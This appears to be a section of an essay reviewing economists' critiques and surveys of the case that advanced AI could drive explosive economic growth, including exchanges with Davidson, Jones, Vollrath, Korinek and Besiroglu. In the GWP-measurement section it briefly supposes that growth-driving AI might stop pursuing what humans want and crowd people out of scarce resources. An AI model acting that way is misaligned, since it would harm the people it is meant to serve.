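| Speed of AI progress after AI takes over the research | Keeps rising on a fixed stock of chips | Jumps, then fades |

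The first three concern the wider economy, and any of them could be misleading for a few years. For example, a new technology's share of income may fall during a price war even if the technology can replace labour. The argument for explosive growth would fail decisively if machines could do almost every job more cheaply than people, firms were free to use them, and output still grew by 3% a year.

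The last measurement tests the software intelligence explosion separately and could give a result much sooner. If AI does replace Anthropic's researchers in 2027, the company's records of algorithmic efficiency and computing use could show within a year or two whether each advance was speeding up the next. A negative result would be strong evidence against the software explosion, but it wouldn't settle whether machines that replace workers throughout the economy could make output grow explosively.

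## Economists' published reviews of the 2021 and 2023 reports

Economists can't yet test the case for explosive growth against national statistics, so their judgments after working through the argument matter. Open Philanthropy asked outside experts to review Davidson's 2021 report and published eight of the reviews. Several include Davidson's answers to the objections and the reviewer's reply.

An appendix to Davidson's report lists Benjamin Jones, Dietrich Vollrath, Paul Gaggl and Leopold Aschenbrenner as reviewers of the final version, and Korinek, Growiec, Trammell and Garfinkel as reviewers of earlier drafts. It describes them only as people with relevant expertise, and it links only to reviews whose writers gave permission. The reviewers were not a random sample of economists, and Davidson had used the work of several of them in the report. Jones, for example, co-wrote the 2017 paper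 on AI and growth, and Korinek and Trammell wrote the survey of models that Davidson relied on. The reviewers' reasons are therefore more useful than a count of how many agreed, which wouldn't show what economists in general believe.

Four of the reviewers are university economists, and they reacted very differently. Jones studies innovation at Northwestern University. Vollrath studies long-run growth at the University of Houston and wrote a book about the slowdown in U.S. growth. Gaggl is a macroeconomist at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, and Korinek works on the economics of AI.

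### What past acceleration can show

Davidson's report pointed out that growth had already risen tenfold, from 0.3% to 3% a year, so another tenfold rise would have a precedent. Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, agreed that growth had accelerated. US income per person is now about 100 times the minimum people need to survive. At 2% a year, a hundredfold rise takes about 230 years, so growth at the modern pace can't have begun much before 1790.

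Jones objected to measuring the acceleration in growth as a ratio. If growth was once 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold to about 3%, and the same reasoning would make 300% growth plausible. If it was once zero, the ratio is infinite. The rise is about 3 percentage points under either assumption, and nothing in history resembles a rise of 30 points. Jones declined to give a probability but called 30% growth very unlikely.

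Davidson replied with an imaginary debate between two economists in 1600. One says that growth has already risen from 0.03% to 0.3% and could rise tenfold again. The other answers that growth has risen by only 0.3 percentage points, and that 3% growth would be absurd because the economy would double in 25 years. The first economist turns out to be right. Davidson accepted that the ratio between growth rates was sensitive to the ancient figures and said he would rely on it less. He suggested using only growth rates that had lasted for several doublings of gross world product, which would exclude rates close to zero.

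That rule still depends on estimates of ancient output, because three doublings take almost 7,000 years at 0.03% a year. The date of the imaginary debate also favours Davidson. An economist who in 1910, soon after growth first passed 3%, expected another tenfold rise would have waited more than a century without seeing it. But Davidson claimed only that the example answers someone who dismisses 30% growth because it sounds crazy, and it does that well.

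Vollrath thought the report treated acceleration as the default and left critics to explain why it might stop. He preferred to start from the 1% to 4% growth seen since about 1850 and ask what could change it. He gave the example of his daughter, whose weight tripled in her first year. At that rate she would have weighed 2.7 billion pounds at 18, but she weighed a little over 100. Biology gives a better prediction of a child's weight than extrapolation does, even though growing up depends on many finely balanced hormone levels. He thought growth theory was also a better guide than extrapolation, despite its knife-edge conditions.

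He also rejected the knife-edge argument against semi-endogenous models, arguing that they work whether or not the number of researchers grows at a steady rate. He did agree that steady growth since 1900 doesn't rule out a change.

Korinek gave a similar warning about extrapolation but applied it to the models as well. Living things stayed microscopic for billions of years, then quickly grew to the size of dinosaurs. A curve fitted to that history would have predicted animals tall enough to touch the moon. Growth models summarise processes that economists don't fully understand, and several unrelated causes may have produced what looks like a single trend. He gave some weight to steady growth, some to acceleration, and a significant amount to neither pattern continuing. He preferred to explain the Industrial Revolution as a structural break.

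Davidson told Vollrath that he had meant to compare two trends, not to treat one as the default, and he edited the abstract. After Korinek's review, he added a warning that every growth model may omit something important.

### Whether the economy could grow a thousandfold

Jones also calculated that 25 years of 30% annual growth would make people 1,000 times richer. (The increase would be about 700-fold, and a thousandfold rise would take 26 years.) US income is only about 100 times the survival minimum, so he concluded that those 25 years would have to bring ten times as much progress as all of human history.

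Davidson answered that most early progress supported more people instead of making each person richer, so income understates that progress. He preferred to compare ten years of 30% growth with the past century of 3% growth. A century of 3% growth produces a 19-fold rise, which would take about 11 years at 30%. Jones accepted that he might have overstated his comparison, but pointed out that a century of 30% growth would multiply income by 250 billion.

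Jones doubted that automation alone could produce so much growth, because more machines don't always produce more of what people want. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them wouldn't get anyone across town faster and might cause traffic jams. Faster travel requires a faster vehicle, which someone has to invent. This objection goes further than the usual bottleneck argument, in which an automated task can expand without limit. It also directly challenges the AK model, where doubling the machines doubles output.

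Inventing the vehicle would take experiments as well as thought. Any set of observations fits infinitely many theories, so researchers need new observations to choose between them. An AI system that needed a larger particle collider to test its ideas would have to wait years for one. Jones also thought that machine learning in 2021 was far from taking over general cognitive work. Progress since then has greatly weakened that objection, but large experiments still take time to build.

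Davidson suggested a way to reach very high output with little invention. Average output per person was about $10,000 a year, while some people spent more than $1 million a year. If everyone could buy what those people buy, output would rise a hundredfold, which would take 18 years at 30% annual growth. AI systems as able as the best human experts could supply unlimited medical advice, teaching and therapy. They could also guide plumbers and factory workers through unfamiliar jobs, and later direct robots.

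Jones replied that this was a different argument from the one in the models, which describe the most advanced economies. Corruption, conflict or insecure property rights keep many poor countries from using existing technology, and Davidson had not explained how AI would solve those problems. Davidson responded that skills also matter. Highly skilled people who move to poor countries earn almost as much there as in rich ones, which suggests that plentiful skilled labour would raise output considerably. His point supports some catching up, but workers with rare skills may earn well partly because they are scarce.

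They also disagreed about how much AI services could add before bottlenecks took over. Jones had calculated that unlimited productivity in half of all tasks would raise income by only 50%. Davidson's calculation gave a fourfold rise. By the formula for weak links, Davidson's answer follows from an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 2/3, and Jones's corresponds to about 0.37. The difference matters a great deal:

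| | Elasticity of 0.37 | Elasticity of 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from unlimited output in half of tasks | 1.5 times | 4 times |
| Years of 30% growth this would supply | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| Share of tasks needed for ten years of 30% growth | 99% | 73% |

These figures assume that displaced workers don't help with the remaining tasks. If they all moved to those tasks and were just as useful, ten years of 30% growth would require unlimited output in 81% or 58% of tasks. Davidson added that AI might avoid the limit by inventing something new that people valued highly, such as a treatment that let them live for 1,000 years.

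Jones expected even useful technology to meet political resistance, with pilots, aircraft owners, doctors, lawyers and public-sector unions fighting the loss of their jobs or investments, as displaced workers already do at ordinary growth rates. Davidson thought AI could do most of a doctor's or lawyer's work while a qualified person approved it. Jones answered that the qualified person would then be the bottleneck. Davidson conceded that resistance could cause long delays, but argued that it couldn't prevent explosive growth permanently, because if one region allowed full automation, either others would copy it or that region would come to dominate world output.

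By the end of the exchange, Jones thought a limited period of 30% growth, such as a decade, was more plausible than sustained growth at that rate. This brings him closer to Davidson than their first exchange suggests, because the outcome to which Davidson gave a probability of about 30% also required only a little more than ten years of such growth. Jones never said how probable he thought a decade of 30% growth was.

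### What people would do with the wealth

Vollrath thought the report had overlooked leisure and demand. The models of research predict productivity, but output also depends on how much people choose to work and invest. If productivity grew by 30% a year and a third of the gain reached wages, pay would rise by 10% a year, and someone who started work at 21 would earn about four times as much by 35. That person could retire, or work one year and travel the next. If people reduced the labour and capital they supplied fast enough, productivity could rise rapidly without any growth in output. He thought this would be a good outcome, though not explosive growth of GWP.

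Leisure probably couldn't offset such growth for long. Labour and capital would have to fall by 23% a year to cancel a 30% annual rise in productivity. At that rate, a 40-hour week would shrink to 15 hours in less than four years and to 3 hours in ten. Davidson also pointed out that people could stop working without reducing output if machines did their jobs. Vollrath agreed that this would probably be true eventually, but replied that people might then choose to own fewer machines, since a family can use only so many robot servants.

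Demand could slow growth even if nobody worked less. This is Baumol's cost disease, described in terms of consumer demand. In Vollrath's example, productivity grows by 50% a year for one product and 10% for another. If people at first spend equally on both and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, overall productivity growth starts at 30% and falls to 17% after ten years and 12% after twenty.

Faster progress in the first product would only bring overall growth down towards 10% sooner. Even 10% would be extraordinary for a whole economy, but Vollrath expected the slowest rate to be much lower in practice, since he couldn't see how AI would improve a massage or an exercise class. Sometimes people don't want more efficiency. He wouldn't want a restaurant meal with his wife to be faster, and he predicted that more people would sell handmade goods and traditional services because they were inefficient.

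Open Philanthropy asked Vollrath how likely explosive growth would be if AI could replace humans in all tasks. He put the chance at about 0% for gross world product (GWP) and about 20% for productivity. Davidson's estimate for GWP, given AI that can replace workers, was about 60%. Both assumed that AI could automate work fully, so the difference comes from Vollrath's expectations about growth after automation, not from doubts about whether AI could achieve it.

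In the emails that followed, Vollrath accepted several points that are hard to reconcile with a probability of zero. Average world income was about a sixth of the US average, and he agreed that billions of people would want to catch up before demand became a serious limit. A sixfold rise would allow almost seven years of 30% annual growth. He was sure that higher productivity would eventually stop further growth, but was open to the limit being 100 or 1,000 times today's level. Growth of 30% a year would reach those levels in 18 or 26 years.

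He also accepted that some wants may have no limit. People will probably always pay for better health, so he could imagine an economy continuing to build robots for medical research long after everyone had enough butlers. Rival countries might also keep buying weapons as prices fell, because each wants more than the others.

He didn't accept Davidson's argument about the spending of the rich. The billionaire Jeff Bezos has far more money than other people, but he doesn't own 60,000 times as many refrigerators. He invests most of his income and probably spends much of the rest on things that take a lot of labour, such as a suit made from hand-spun yarn. Vollrath imagined 99 people who each consume one unit of goods, and one Bezos who consumes 10,000. An ordinary unit takes one unit of inputs to make, and one of Bezos's takes two:

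| | Goods | Inputs | Goods per unit of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Bezos and 99 ordinary people | 10,099 | 20,099 | 0.502 |
| 100 people who all live like Bezos | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 0.500 |

In Vollrath's example, productivity falls slightly although everyone else is far richer. If there were a million people and still only one Bezos, productivity would fall from 0.99 to 0.5. But the example does little to show that output can't explode, because consumption rises 99-fold. That rise takes about 100 times as many inputs, which is impossible if the inputs are human workers, but proponents of explosive growth predict exactly such an increase in machines that can build more machines. The example is therefore stronger evidence against explosive productivity than against explosive output, although Vollrath gave explosive output the lower probability.

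Two years later, in *Economic Growth Blog*, Vollrath again argued that AI would not cause explosive growth. He imagined AI making farmland ten times as productive. The world already produces enough food for everyone, so people might grow the same amount on a tenth of the land. This would greatly benefit the environment without increasing farm output. But GWP would stay the same only if nobody used the freed land, workers and machines to produce anything else.

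Gaggl was also concerned about limits to consumption, but he thought explosive growth could last for decades before reaching them. He took $4 billion, the amount by which Bill Gates's wealth grew between 2017 and 2018, as a rough maximum for one person's annual consumption. By his figures, world output averaged about $23,000 per person, so at 30% growth the average would take 46 years to reach $4 billion. If the population grew to 100 billion in the meantime, it would take only ten years longer. At 2% growth, it would take more than 600 years.

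As Vollrath's point about Bezos implies, an increase in wealth is a poor measure of what someone can consume. If people had everything they wanted at $1 million a year, 30% growth would get them there in 14 years. Gaggl's calculation still shows why satiation might end an explosion without preventing one. Davidson replied that better technology could keep raising consumption without using more resources. Gaggl agreed that growth might continue, but said people with enough of everything might want variety, which could make them happier without raising GWP.

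### Automated research as the strongest argument

Although Vollrath gave explosive growth in output a low probability, he considered automated research the best argument for it. If the number of researchers grows by 2% a year and the number of AI systems by 20%, replacing the researchers with AI would make productivity grow about ten times faster. This holds even if ideas keep getting harder to find.

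That follows from the formula g = λn/β, because n rises from 2% to 20%. With an r of 0.32, the estimate for the US economy, steady productivity growth would rise from 0.6% to 6.4%. Growth can therefore rise tenfold and still be far below 30%. Vollrath also pointed to older work by Solow and Olivier de La Grandville, in which a high enough elasticity of substitution between machines and labour is enough to sustain growth.

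Gaggl likewise preferred models in which ideas get harder to find. He compared research to fishing in a large pond, where humans catch fewer fish as the pond empties but sufficiently capable AI might keep catching them quickly. He found it plausible that AI could completely replace people in research while people were still needed to make the resulting products. He thought growth could then exceed 2%, and answered "why not?" to his own question of whether it might exceed 30%.

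Korinek accepted the more general mechanism, which follows from his own rule about accumulable inputs. He took seriously the possibility that growth could accelerate over periods that matter to people, though not forever, and suggested that energy might limit it in the short term. He agreed with Davidson that historical growth curves couldn't predict when AI would arrive. Such a prediction would require evidence that machines had gradually become better substitutes for labour over the past two centuries, and he saw no clear sign of this in the data. He thought growth models would be most useful for checking whether the economy was moving towards increasing returns.

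### Whether GWP would show the change

All of this assumes that explosive growth would appear in GWP. Korinek's first reaction to the report was to ask, "growth in what?" Economists designed GDP to measure production for humans. It includes the goods and services people consume, and investment such as new data centres. The electricity and maintenance that keep an AI system running usually count as intermediate goods, like the flour in a loaf of bread, so national accounts don't add them to GDP separately.

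He imagined two islands that trade with each other. Humans on one sell oil, and AI systems on the other sell services. Technology on the AI island doubles every year. The humans enjoy the services, but these make up only a small part of what they consume, and energy gets more expensive for them as the AI systems use more of it. If AI services accounted for 2% of human consumption and doubled in a year, they would add only about 2 percentage points to consumption growth. Meanwhile, the AI island's output could almost double every year.

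Korinek thought one of the most likely outcomes was that AI would take off while measured human output stagnated. Living standards might even fall, he wrote, if AI systems made scarce resources too expensive. Gaggl raised a related worry, that the AI driving the growth might stop pursuing what humans want. Tracking only gross world product (GWP) could therefore miss the most important change.

The objection is limited because new data centres and robots count as investment. If the AI economy grew by building more of them, and statisticians recorded the construction, GWP would rise quickly even if people consumed little more. The AK model predicts this kind of growth. Korinek's scenario is therefore most convincing if most of what AI systems produce for one another is never recorded in human accounts.

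In his exchange with Jones, Davidson credited Korinek with distinguishing human output from output that includes what AI systems and robots consume. He thought the second kind could grow by 30% a year for longer than the first.

### Few economists' reviews of the 2023 report

Economists' reviews of Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds are much harder to find. Davidson thanked Korinek and Growiec, among many others, for feedback, but that doesn't show whether they agreed with him. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, one reviewer answered a set of questions, starting with which parts they had read and how they would summarise the method. The reviewer had read the summaries, the mathematical description and a few sections in depth, tried the interactive model, and skimmed the rest.

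Trent Kannegieter's *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* deals more with AI research than with growth theory. Kannegieter thought that a shortage of good data would slow progress in robotics and in specialised fields, and that artificial data would help only if it was accurate and included unusual cases about as often as they occur in reality. He also argued that AI wouldn't stop rival companies from duplicating research, since Microsoft and Google were unlikely to combine their AI workforces.

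Davidson replied that λ could be higher for AI, because copies of a model don't become less able as their number grows, whereas human recruits do. If adding more copies still helped very little, a company could run fewer copies at a higher speed. This addresses crowding within a company better than duplicated work between rivals.

Another critic questioned the economic theory behind the simulation. Davidson replied that one of the papers cited against him tested older endogenous models, in which a permanent change in policy changes growth permanently. Semi-endogenous models don't predict this. He had also used a wide range for the returns to research in case the historical relationship broke down. A wider range helps if the returns are uncertain, but it doesn't correct a model that omits an important limit.

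In November 2023, the Foundation for American Innovation judged both the 2021 report and Erdil and Besiroglu's review to be useful as thought experiments but limited in their methods.

### How the reviewers judged each claim

In a later online discussion, Davidson acknowledged that two of his 2021 reviewers thought explosive growth much less likely than he did. He said the reviews still made him less worried that he had missed something important, because he now understood why some experts disagreed and could answer them. Vollrath began his review by naming two major omissions, so it only partly supports this. The table classifies what four of the reviewers wrote, including what they conceded in later exchanges.

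| Claim | Jones | Vollrath | Gaggl | Korinek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past acceleration makes 30% growth plausible | Rejected: growth rose by 3 points, never 30 | Rejected, though recent steady growth doesn't rule it out | Qualified: doubted projections over the very long run | Qualified: one possibility among several |
| AI that replaces workers could make growth accelerate | Qualified: it must do every task, and more machines must mean more output | Qualified: more likely for productivity than for output | Accepted | Accepted |
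| Automated research could greatly speed up innovation | Qualified: experiments and other bottlenecks remain | Accepted: the best argument for an explosion | Accepted | Not discussed separately |
| Steady growth depends on a knife-edge condition | Not discussed | Rejected for semi-endogenous models | Not discussed | Qualified: what matters is whether the condition fits the evidence |
| World output could grow by 30% a year for a decade or more | Qualified: very unlikely, but a decade is more plausible than a century | Rejected: about 0% | Accepted as possible | Qualified: AI could take off without it |
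| GWP is a good measure of AI's effect | Not discussed | Qualified: productivity can rise without it | Qualified: variety and happiness can rise without it | Qualified: it misses much of what AI systems produce and use |

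## Surveys of economists and their wider published debate

Surveys include more economists than Open Philanthropy's reviews did, but the economists give shorter answers. The survey that Davidson relied on for growth to 2100 did not mention AI.

### A survey of growth to 2100

In *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018) asked a panel of experts how fast income per person would grow through 2100. They wanted the answers for climate forecasts and concluded that uncertainty about growth makes extreme climate change more likely than forecasters had assumed. The central estimate for the world was 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Every expert was at least 90% sure that average growth would stay below 5%.

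Davidson acknowledged in 2021 that these answers were in tension with his own conclusion, but gave three reasons to treat them with caution. First, few people specialise in forecasting growth over most of a century. The experts rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10 on average, where 5 meant someone who had studied the subject without specialising in it. Second, they saw growth figures for 1900 to 2000 and answered a warm-up question about recent US growth, but were not shown the longer record or prompted to consider advanced AI. Third, they were not asked about outcomes they thought less than 10% likely, so an expert could have given explosive growth a 9% chance without this showing in the results, although Davidson doubted that anyone did.

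The 5% figure is also compatible with a decade of explosive growth. If income per person grew by 2% a year for 80 years and by 30% a year for ten, the average would be only 4.8%. Still, under a normal curve with the panel's mean and standard deviation, an average that high has less than a 1% chance. The survey is good evidence that experts who weren't prompted to think about AI expected ordinary growth, but very weak evidence about what they would expect from machines that can replace workers.

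### Polls that ask about AI

The Kent Clark Center at the University of Chicago regularly polls prominent economists. In late 2025 it asked its US and European panels whether AI would lead to a "substantial increase" in the growth of income per person in the United States and Western Europe over the next ten years. The center's *AI and Growth* reports that 46% of the US panel agreed or strongly agreed, 47% were uncertain and 8% disagreed, with responses weighted by confidence. The European results were almost the same.

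The question didn't define "substantial". Olivier Blanchard of the Peterson Institute agreed with the statement because he thought AI would more likely than not add at least half a percentage point to annual productivity growth. An economist could therefore agree with it and still find 30% growth absurd.

An earlier Kent Clark Center poll, *AI and Productivity Growth*, asked whether ten years of AI use would raise growth substantially more over the following two decades than the internet had over the previous two. *The Great Inflection?* (2023), by Clancy and Besiroglu, cites what appears to be the same poll, in which only 20% expected AI to have the larger effect and 61% were uncertain.

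### Growth forecasts for a world with very capable AI

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) dealt with two of Davidson's three objections. They described advanced AI in detail, and most of the economists they recruited study AI, growth or technological change. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average, and the researchers paid the experts $100 an hour.

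Respondents first forecast US growth given everything they believed about AI, then forecast it again for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks. Automated researchers finish years of work in days or months, and robots can help in any home or factory. A capability counted only if AI could provide it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The survey team also told respondents that regulation, social norms or practical difficulties might delay the use of AI.

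On average, the economists gave a 14% chance to the rapid scenario and a 61% chance to either moderate or rapid progress. Their median forecast for annual GDP growth was 2.5%, both for 2025–29 and for 2045–49. That is above most official forecasts, which are close to 2% for the first period and lower for the second, but it is in line with past growth. The next table shows respondents' forecasts for 2045–49 under the rapid scenario.

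| Group | Median forecast of annual US growth | Median 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |
| AI experts | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |

The AI experts expected more growth than the economists did, but their median forecast was still far below 30%. These forecasts are the clearest evidence so far that most economists do not accept the forecast of explosive growth, even when asked to assume technology close to what the growth models require.

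Other answers help explain why. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 62% now. So the economists expected people to keep doing much of the work long after machines could do most of it. In the models, growth becomes explosive when machines actually replace workers, and the economists mainly doubted that this replacement would quickly follow once machines were capable of the work. In their written explanations, they most often cited slow and uneven adoption, pointing out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. In a shorter post under the same title, the Forecasting Research Institute adds that several economists doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

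Some respondents with the highest growth forecasts expected a wave of scientific breakthroughs. Others thought US GDP might stop being a useful measure in a radically changed world, a concern similar to Korinek's question about what would be growing.

Davidson's third objection applies to this survey too. Respondents gave their 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles and were not asked about 30% growth. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario into one distribution, its 90th percentile was 8.4% for 2045–49. So as a group, the economists gave 30% growth in those years less than a 10% chance, but the results don't show whether that chance was 5% or practically zero. The survey also covers one country and two five-year periods, whereas Davidson's forecast was for the world at any time before 2100.

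The survey has weaknesses as well. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and about 3% finished it. Only two of the economists came from the group of Nobel laureates and other well-known names. The survey website displayed historical growth prominently, which may have pulled forecasts towards past rates.

The economist Tom Cunningham concluded in 2025 that forecasters disagree about how good AI will get, not about what good AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues found the opposite in their survey. For growth in 2025–29, disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI accounted for 16% of the total variation in economists' forecasts, while disagreement about which level AI would reach accounted for 0.3%. Most of the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. The 16% figure may be somewhat too high, because economists could imagine different technology when reading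 the same scenario. Many assumed that AI's cognitive abilities would improve faster than the scenario described and that robots would improve more slowly.

If that finding is right, rapid AI progress won't change economists' growth forecasts much until they see its effects in the economy. A separate panel in February 2026 gave some support for this. Its members considered the rapid scenario more likely than the main survey's respondents did, but made about the same economic forecasts. Both surveys ended before Anthropic reported in August 2026 how much of its research was done by AI.

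### Clancy and Besiroglu

The fullest public debate about explosive growth was between Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu, in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2023. Clancy, the sceptic, was an economist at Open Philanthropy, which had published Davidson's report. Besiroglu worked at MIT and Epoch.

Besiroglu and Clancy defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century, lasting at least a decade. Assuming AI that could do most or all human tasks, Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65%. Clancy put it at 10 to 20%, with most of that probability on growth near the bottom of the explosive range. Besiroglu also thought it about 80% likely that such AI would exist by 2100, which makes his overall probability about 52%.

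They agreed that AI would raise growth and that earlier accelerations make another one possible. They also thought that explosive growth would probably need either complete automation or much faster automation than in the past. Clancy didn't dispute the theory, and wrote in his newsletter, in *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?*, that "some pretty mainstream models" imply the claim.

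They disagreed about whether that would happen. Clancy relied on the Aghion, Jones and Jones model, in which steady automation is compatible with steady growth. He applied it to research, where the increasing difficulty of finding ideas uses up the labour that automation frees each year. He saw the twentieth century as an example, because machines replaced dockworkers, assembly-line workers and human calculators while growth hardly changed.

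Besiroglu replied that even partial automation, with people still essential for a quarter of tasks, could raise output ten- to a hundredfold. Whether such a rise counts as explosive growth depends on how fast it happens. Suppose machines can do unlimited amounts of 75% of tasks, the displaced workers are just as useful in the rest, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Under the formula for weak links, output then rises 16-fold. Growth averages 20% a year if the change takes 15 years, which meets their definition, but 2.8% a year if it takes a century.

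He gave another figure that depends heavily on the elasticity. With 75% of tasks automated, he thought ten times as many digital workers would have the same effect as doubling all human workers. This implies an elasticity of about 0.34. At 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti later used, no number of digital workers would have that effect unless the displaced people also helped with the remaining tasks.

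Besiroglu expected the change to be fast because a sufficiently general AI system could take over many tasks at once. Earlier machines each automated a small part of production, and firms had to reorganise around them. Companies could also improve AI by buying more computing power instead of waiting for engineers to have ideas. By his figures, the computing power used to train AI systems had already grown about 100-million-fold in a decade, although his doubling time of six months implies only a millionfold. Clancy pointed out that the increase in computing power had not made the economy grow faster.

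Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow automation. Crops take a season to grow, and some jobs leave no data for a machine to learn from. New drugs need approval, audiences like live performers, and rival advertisers might use AI mainly to cancel out each other's efforts. He didn't think any one of these would prevent explosive growth, but he thought together they probably would.

Besiroglu answered some of these objections individually. For example, he argued that an AI-run space company could test a hundred rocket designs at once instead of one a year. That would be wasteful, but a richer economy could afford it if tests were the bottleneck. Clancy found many of these replies speculative. He also argued more generally that economists build models by leaving things out, and that an omission that is harmless at 2% growth might matter a great deal at 20%. He added that if pure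 reasoning is too weak to predict a transformed economy, a technology that supplies much more reasoning may also change the world less than its supporters expect.

Besiroglu ended by calling anything between 25% and 75% reasonable. By April 2025 he was more confident. The introduction to an interview on the Dwarkesh podcast describes him and Erdil as convinced that explosive growth is coming, but doubtful that an intelligence explosion is plausible. They had also founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, which gave them a financial interest in the outcome.

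### Acemoglu's low estimate

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize. According to Karger and colleagues, "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" estimates that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to TFP growth. At that rate, AI would raise productivity by about 0.7% over a decade.

This kind of accounting multiplies the share of the economy's work that AI takes over by the average saving on that work. For example, a saving of 14% on tasks that make up 5% of the economy gives a gain of 0.7%. The result is small if either number is small, and Acemoglu thought most of the tasks AI could affect were either worth little or too hard to automate reliably. His estimate assumes near-term adoption of AI much like the systems of 2024. It doesn't include AI that can do nearly everything, or a feedback loop in which AI speeds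 up the research that improves AI.

Economists who used similar methods with different assumptions estimated larger gains than Acemoglu. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, and OECD economists 0.25 to 0.6. The highest estimate is almost 20 times Acemoglu's, but it would still leave US growth below 4%. Aghion also co-wrote the 2017 paper that set out the conditions for a singularity. He and Bunel expected the gains to be temporary unless AI also automated the production of ideas.

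Acemoglu and the proponents of explosive growth are therefore mostly answering different questions. He estimates how much AI will add to output by 2034, while the growth models describe what would happen if machines replaced workers, so neither result answers the other question. They do disagree about how soon machines could replace workers.

Acemoglu answered "uncertain" in the Kent Clark Center's earlier poll. In the late-2025 poll he was among the few who disagreed that AI would substantially raise growth within ten years, although he also wrote of "huge uncertainty". He argued that the necessary applications "aren't around yet" and that complex organisations would take time to adopt them. The Center reports that Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago expected substantial gains but thought official statistics would probably understate them at first.

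### From the margins into the working papers

Explosive growth has become an ordinary subject for economics papers. Much of this work has come out through the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which issues working papers by leading economists for discussion, usually before a journal has accepted them. Nordhaus's singularity tests appeared there in 2015 and in a journal in 2021. The paper by Aghion and the two Joneses was published in an NBER conference volume in 2019. It treated the subject cautiously, with one section on singularities and others on ordinary automation and the behaviour of firms. Trammell, who evaluated it for The Unjournal, called it the best economics paper yet published on the subject, but complained that it "somewhat deemphasizes the most radical growth possibilities".

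Later papers made those possibilities their main subject. The NBER published Trammell and Korinek's survey of growth models as a working paper in 2023. A year later Korinek modelled an economy after human-level AI in which productivity could grow by more than 18% a year while wages collapsed unless governments redistributed income. In 2026 the NBER series included the research-network model by Davidson and colleagues, five years after Davidson made his case in a report for a grant-maker.

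A few people wrote much of this literature, and Korinek wrote or co-wrote all three of the later papers. The number of papers is a poor guide to how many economists have changed their minds. Publication in the series shows that the argument is now in a form other economists can check and criticise, not that they endorse it.

The survey by Karger and colleagues, which gives evidence that most economists don't expect explosive growth, received funding from Open Philanthropy. It appeared in the same NBER series and the same year as Davidson's model of explosive growth, and Basil Halperin is an author of both papers.
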